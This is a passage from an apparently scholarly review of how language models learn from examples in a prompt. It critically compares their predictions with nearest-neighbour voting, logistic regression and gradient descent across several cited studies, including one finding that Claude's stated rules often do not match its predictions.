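Garnelo and Czarnecki do not claim to have found the mechanism. They had no access to Claude's weights or internal vectors, so they could not look for intermediate quantities as researchers have done with purpose-trained transformers. Their results on wide tables come from Claude alone, since they tested Qwen only in two dimensions. The earlier results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make it less likely that only Claude has trouble with many features, but later models may handle wide tables better.

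### The rules that Claude states

Asking the model how it made its predictions might avoid these difficulties. In a separate experiment on the 20 two-dimensional tasks, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 160 labelled points and asked it to label 40 more, explain its rule and write it as a formula. They then drew the boundary the formula implied and judged by eye whether the predictions and the explanation fitted the true regions.

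| Predictions fit the data | Explanation fits the data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

The four tasks in the middle row are the clearest evidence that Claude's explanations are unreliable. Claude labelled the points well but described a rule with a different boundary, so it cannot have used that rule to make its predictions. Claude 3 Opus's explanations in regression were unreliable in the same way. Even in the six tasks where both the labels and the rule were right, Claude could have predicted the labels by some other method and worked out the rule separately.

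The ten tasks in the last row also qualify the claim that Claude does well in two dimensions. Its predictions did not fit the data in half of them, although it had more examples than in the grid experiment. Asking for a formula may have changed how Claude made its predictions. Claude may also have done badly on some of the same tasks in the grid experiment, since it could agree closely with a Gaussian process even when both were wrong. On a fine checkerboard with 60 examples, for instance, both could miss the same squares.

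### Giving the model its nearest neighbours

If a language model has trouble comparing rows with many columns, it should do better when software compares them first. *Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open language models on 19 datasets with 6 to 57 features. For each query, a program found the eight closest training rows and gave them to the language model with their labels, ordered from nearest to farthest. The classical method took a vote among the same eight labels, with more weight for closer rows.

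The vote was right on 85.5% of queries on average. The best language model, Gemma3-27B, was right on 85.3%, a difference well within the margin of error, and the other three were 2 to 4 points behind the vote. Gemma3-27B and the vote also made many of the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that one was right and the other wrong on only 6.6% of queries. If their errors had been independent, with the same accuracies on each dataset, this would have happened on about 23%.

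The number of features did not seem to matter much here. Gemma3-27B and the vote differed in this way on 6% of queries in a dataset with 57 features, and on 23% in a diabetes dataset with 8. This suggests that models have more trouble finding or comparing the relevant rows in wide tables than using them afterwards. The evidence is not conclusive, because Garnelo and Czarnecki used different models and datasets. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 the nearest rows from the 11 datasets would be a direct test.

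Matching the vote is also easier than matching the whole nearest-neighbour method. The program had already found the nearest rows, and the model was told in the prompt that they were the most similar ones, so it could do well by picking the most frequent label without looking at the features. When all eight labels were the same, the language models and the vote had almost identical accuracy. In another test, Wang and colleagues chose eight examples with balanced labels from the 32 nearest, and accuracy fell by 7 points for Gemma3-12B and 11 for Qwen3-8B. These drops are consistent with the models relying on counting labels, although balancing the labels also replaced some close rows with more distant ones.

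However, when the eight labels split four to four, three of the four language models were more accurate than the weighted vote, Gemma3-27B by 3.6 points. They must have used something besides the label counts, such as the feature values, the order of the rows or knowledge about what the columns meant. When five to seven of the eight labels agreed, the vote was more accurate than every language model, because the models predicted against a correct majority more often than they corrected a wrong one.

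## Language models prompted with text examples, compared with logistic regression and nearest neighbours

Most prompts contain words rather than coordinates. A typical one gives ten film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", then a review to be labelled. Classical learners need numerical inputs, so a researcher must first convert each review into numbers, and the choice of conversion method affects the result of the comparison. The earliest work on text avoided this problem by comparing the prompted language model with the same model fine-tuned on the same examples.

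### Prompting as hidden fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that GPT models learn from a prompt by implicit gradient descent. They used the same resemblance between attention and a gradient step as von Oswald and colleagues. Without the softmax, the output of an attention head for a query vector $q$ is

$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,q,\qquad \Delta W=\sum_i (Vx_i)(Kx_i)^\top ,$$

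where $W_0$ comes from the query's own text and the $x_i$ are the internal vectors of the tokens in the examples. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of products, each an error signal times an input, so Dai and colleagues call the vectors $Vx_i$ "meta-gradients". But an error signal measures how wrong a prediction was, and nothing in the formula makes $Vx_i$ do that. The formula holds for any weights, including random ones.

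The case therefore depends on their experiments, which used two GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and six classification datasets. They prompted each model with up to 32 examples and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples in the same order. To keep fine-tuning close to prompting, they took one step per example and updated only the key and value matrices.

Prompting was usually far more accurate than fine-tuning. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the smaller model was right 70.5% of the time without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% when prompted with examples. Part of this gap may come from the choice of examples, since Dai and colleagues selected the sets that worked best for prompting.

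They instead emphasise how often prompting succeeded on queries that the model got wrong without examples but right after fine-tuning. Prompting got 86% of these right with the smaller model and 89% with the larger. Any accurate method would score well on this measure, whatever its mechanism. On SST-2, the smaller model scored 91.8%, slightly below its accuracy on all queries. Across the six datasets, the scores were 10 to 13 points above overall accuracy, but most of the difference came from two datasets, one of which has only 56 queries.

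Dai and colleagues also measured how prompting and fine-tuning each changed the models' attention outputs. The cosine similarity between the two changes averaged about 0.2, compared with zero for random changes. The attention weights under prompting were also more similar to those of the fine-tuned model than to those of the original model (0.44 versus 0.34 for the smaller model).

### The same scores from untrained models

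Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated these measurements on the smaller model and found two faults, the first in the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues scaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting the original output, so part of the original vector stays in the differences for both prompting and fine-tuning and raises their similarity. On this measure, two unrelated random changes, each as long as the original vector, would score 0.15. Without the scaling, the average similarity between prompting and fine-tuning fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

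The second fault is a missing baseline. A network with random weights cannot learn in context, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. On five datasets, the corrected score averaged 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained network, which removes most of the support that the attention outputs gave to the claim. The attention weights provide slightly stronger evidence. When Deutch and colleagues compared changes in those weights, the trained network averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, though one dataset accounts for much of the gap.

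They also point out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer depends only on earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning the update to a layer also depends on later layers. A version of gradient descent that trains each layer separately came closer to prompting, with a corrected score of 0.17. The updates from the two versions of gradient descent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.2. Scores this low are therefore weak evidence either way, since two procedures that both follow gradients can score just as low.

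Deutch and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term "gradient descent". In the work on linear regression, it means fitting a small linear model that exists only in the transformer's activations. Dai and colleagues use it to mean gradient descent on the transformer's own weights. The rebuttal applies only to the claim by Dai and colleagues, so the claim from the linear regression work remains open.

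### The order of the examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, raised a different objection. Gradient descent on all the examples together gives the same result in any order, but reordering a prompt changes a language model's answers. They confirmed this on the language model LLaMA-7B with ten orderings of eight examples from AG News, the news-topic dataset mentioned earlier.

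Deutch and colleagues reply that processing the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, makes gradient descent depend on their order too. We can see this in the small numerical prompt from earlier sections, using initial weights of zero and a learning rate of 1. Each step adds to the weights the example's input multiplied by the error, which is the example's output minus the current prediction. Taking the input (1, 0) with output 2 first and (1, 1) with output 1 second gives the weights (1, −1) and a prediction of −1 at (0, 1). The reverse order gives the weights (2, 1) and a prediction of 1.

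Shen and colleagues did test two optimisers that process the examples in small batches, and prompting was still much more sensitive to order. However, they trained for up to 200 passes and measured only every 20, and the optimisers' sensitivity to order faded as training went on. In the numerical example, both orders reach the least-squares weights (2, −1) after a second pass. The experiment therefore does not rule out the single pass that Dai and colleagues proposed.

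Shen and colleagues also compared the ten tokens that each model considered most probable. Prompting and fine-tuning had fewer of these tokens in common than two prompts with the same examples in different orders. But models fine-tuned with different learning rates and training times also had few in common, so overlap can be low even when both models are trained by gradient descent. The difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss. Fine-tuning on eight AG News examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%, roughly what prompting achieved with far fewer.

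To test the claim about a small internal model, they fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, where such a model might be, and found similar gaps, but they could not try every subset of the weights. They also object that von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's are not. This objection is weaker, because rotating the internal vectors turns those matrices into equivalent ones with few zeros.

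Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, directly measured how much a gradient step on the model itself can replace a prompt. They asked a small Llama model questions about passages of text. It answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in the prompt, and 47.3% after one gradient step on the passage instead. Training the model beforehand to make such steps more useful raised the second figure to 58.6%, and to 72.0% with a restricted type of update. The experiment used passages rather than labelled examples, but the gap between prompting and a gradient step is large, and ordinary pretraining evidently does not close it.

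### Do surprising examples count for more?

One behavioural test supports the gradient account. In logistic regression, as shown earlier, a gradient step gives more weight to surprising examples. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, looked for the same pattern in language models using *structural priming*, an effect known from psychology. People who have just read "Ann gave Bob a book" are more likely to say "Eve sent Tom a letter" rather than "Eve sent a letter to Tom". The effect is stronger when the first sentence uses a construction that is unusual for its verb, which psychologists call the *inverse frequency effect*.

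Zhou and colleagues tested versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-3 on 92,400 pairs of sentences with 22 verbs. The models showed the inverse frequency effect when the first sentence was in the prompt, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Fine-tuning on the first sentence also produced the effect. They conclude that in this case in-context learning is driven by errors, as gradient descent is. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) also reports the inverse frequency effect in language models.

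A learner that only counts also produces this pattern. If a construction made up a share $p$ of $n$ past sentences, seeing it once more raises the share by $(1-p)/(n+1)$. With nine past sentences, the increase is 0.08 when $p$ is 0.2 and 0.02 when $p$ is 0.8. Many Bayesian learners behave similarly, so the effect is good evidence that language models give more weight to surprising examples, but it does not distinguish gradient descent from these other methods.

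The search for an error signal inside a model has had mixed results. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, recorded internal vectors of Llama-2-13B after a series of sentences with the same verb and construction, averaged them, and added the average while the model read a new sentence without the earlier ones. This reproduced priming but not the inverse frequency effect. They also found a direction in the vectors that tracked how unexpected the construction was, and editing it shifted the model's preferences as predicted. The information is available to the model, but they found no sign that it drives the effect of the unedited vectors. They took vectors only from the verb's position, so the signal could arise elsewhere.

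### Six datasets and three language models

None of these experiments compares a language model with a classical learner. Narnoli and Surdeanu compared GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B with logistic regression and nearest neighbours on six text datasets, with roughly 900 to 1,700 queries each and 1, 10, 20 or 30 examples per prompt. For every query, they chose the most similar training texts as the prompt examples, using Sentence-BERT, a separate model that turns a sentence into a vector (its *embedding*). Both classical learners received the same examples.

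Their main nearest-neighbour classifier takes a majority vote among the prompt examples. They fitted logistic regression to word-frequency features of the same texts, not to the embeddings. The table gives percentage accuracies with 10 examples and the kappa between GPT-4o-mini and the nearest-neighbour vote.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Llama | Qwen | Kappa |
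|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 88 | 88 | 89 | 88 | 88 | 0.87 |
| News Category (topics) | 82 | 83 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 0.67 |
| AuTexTification (human or machine text) | 59 | 58 | 58 | 54 | 52 | 0.09 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 78 | 78 | 78 | 71 | 50 | 0.33 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 72 | 73 | 92 | 90 | 93 | 0.44 |
| SemEval-2019 (sentiment) | 46 | 56 | 70 | 62 | 59 | 0.30 |

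On AG News all five methods are almost equally accurate, but on SST-2 the language models are about 20 percentage points more accurate than the other methods. The language models barely needed the examples on SST-2. With a single example, GPT-4o-mini classified 92% of queries correctly and Qwen 94%, compared with 68% for copying that example's label.

The results on Implicit Prompts show why Narnoli and Surdeanu used kappa. By their figures, GPT-4o-mini and the vote gave the same label on about 93% of queries. But both labelled nearly every query as offensive, so they would have agreed on about 89% by chance, and kappa is only 0.33.

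Most of the kappa of 0.44 on SST-2 comes from both methods being right, not from similar mistakes. They agreed on about 72% of queries. With accuracies of 92% and 72%, they would agree on 68% if their errors were independent and could agree on at most 80%.

The language models differ most clearly from the two classical learners when all ten examples have the same label, because the classical learners can then predict only that label. GPT-4o-mini predicted a different label on 13% of such queries in SST-2 and 31% in SemEval-2019, and Qwen did so on 64% in Implicit Prompts. In these cases the language models were using something besides the examples.

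### Relevant examples and higher agreement

Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute the differences between datasets to how relevant the examples are. One of their AG News queries is a headline about airlines cutting flights at O'Hare airport, and nine of its ten examples are headlines about the same story. For SemEval-2019, the most similar texts were often irrelevant to the query's sentiment. A person judged the relevance of the examples for 50 queries per dataset, and the language models judged it for all queries.

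Across the six datasets, the correlation between human-judged relevance and GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the vote (measured by kappa) was 0.56 with one example, 0.73 with 10 and 0.80 with 20. The researchers conclude that language models behave like nearest neighbours when the examples are relevant and otherwise rely on what they learned in training.

With only six datasets, such a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. For Qwen with 20 examples, the correlation with the model's own relevance judgements was about zero. Much of the pattern also comes from the two news datasets, where both methods are accurate, and that accuracy alone raises kappa. On Implicit Prompts and SST-2, GPT-4o-mini rated about 90% of the examples relevant, yet its kappa with the vote was below 0.5.

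To test the second half of the conclusion, they compared the models' answers when given ten poor examples with their answers when given none. GPT-4o-mini hardly changed its answers on News Category and AuTexTification, where kappa was 0.98 and 0.96. But across all models and datasets, only 7 of the 18 kappas were above 0.6, so poor examples often affected the answers. Falling back on prior knowledge plausibly explains some cases, especially SST-2, but it is not a general rule.

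### Nearest neighbours or gradient descent?

Narnoli and Surdeanu also conclude that in-context learning is closer to nearest neighbours than to gradient descent, for which logistic regression is the stand-in. This is plausible, since Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude labels two-dimensional points much like a nearest-neighbour method does, but the evidence from text is thin. The table averages the kappas over the six datasets, with 50 queries from each.

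| Language model | Neighbours, 10 examples | Logistic, 10 examples | Neighbours, 20 examples | Logistic, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Llama | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Qwen | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Nearest neighbours lead by 0.01 to 0.04 in five of the six comparisons, and logistic regression leads by 0.05 in the other. The standard error of one kappa from 50 queries is about 0.12 for two balanced classes and a kappa of 0.5, so averages over six datasets can easily shift by as much as these differences. With a single example, the two methods make the same predictions, because Narnoli and Surdeanu made logistic regression copy that example's label.

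The design also favours nearest neighbours. Sentence-BERT had already searched the training set for each query, so a language model could match the vote by picking the most frequent label in its prompt, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Logistic regression had to learn from the words in ten short texts. Many of a query's words would appear in none of them, so few of the fitted weights would apply to the query. The comparison therefore confounds the learning method with the features, and neither method uses the language model's own features.

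The contrast itself is also less sharp than it sounds. Suppose logistic regression for $C$ classes, without intercepts, starts from zero weights, so that every class has probability $1/C$. After one gradient step, the score of class $c$ for the query is

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\Big[\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}-\frac1C\sum_i x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}\Big].$$

The second sum is the same for every class, so the step favours the class whose examples have the largest total similarity to the query. If the $x_i$ are embeddings of length 1, this is exactly a nearest-neighbour vote weighted by cosine similarity. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that such a weighted vote performed almost identically to the unweighted one. Their nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore close to a single gradient step, and a language model that matched it perfectly would not be evidence against gradient descent. They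 acknowledge that a nonlinear model fitted by gradient descent might match the language model better than logistic regression did.

### A fairer comparison

A better test would draw the prompt examples at random and reuse the same prompt for many queries. The majority label in the prompt would then be the same for every query, and a language model's predictions could resemble those of nearest neighbours only if the model itself identified which examples are close to each query.

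All the classical learners should also use the same features, ideally the language model's own internal vectors for each text. Getting these vectors requires a model with public weights, such as Llama. The choice of layer matters, so researchers should choose it using separate datasets before measuring agreement.

Researchers could control for a language model's prior knowledge by assigning two labels to the example texts at random. No query would then have a correct answer, so the language model and the simpler method could not agree just because both were right. Any agreement beyond what the label frequencies explain would have to come from using the examples in similar ways. Replacing "positive" and "negative" with meaningless names is not enough, because a model can still tell which reviews are positive and work out which name means what.

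Finally, the score should be based on queries where the classical learners disagree. Suppose two of them give the same label on 900 of 1,000 two-class queries, and the language model matches the first on 60 of the other 100. Its overall rates of agreement with the two learners then differ by only 2 percentage points. On the disputed queries, it matches the first learner 60 times and the second 40 times, which is about two standard errors from an even split.

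Researchers could create such disagreements deliberately by repeating examples. Suppose three identical examples have label A and the embedding (1, 0), one example has label B and the embedding (0, 1), and the query is at (0.6, 0.8). The weighted vote gives A 1.8 and B 0.8, and a single gradient step also favours A. Least squares and unpenalised logistic regression, run to convergence, both predict B, because copies of an example they already fit barely change the result. A language model's answers to many prompts of this kind would help show whether it adds up votes from similar examples or fits a classifier to them.
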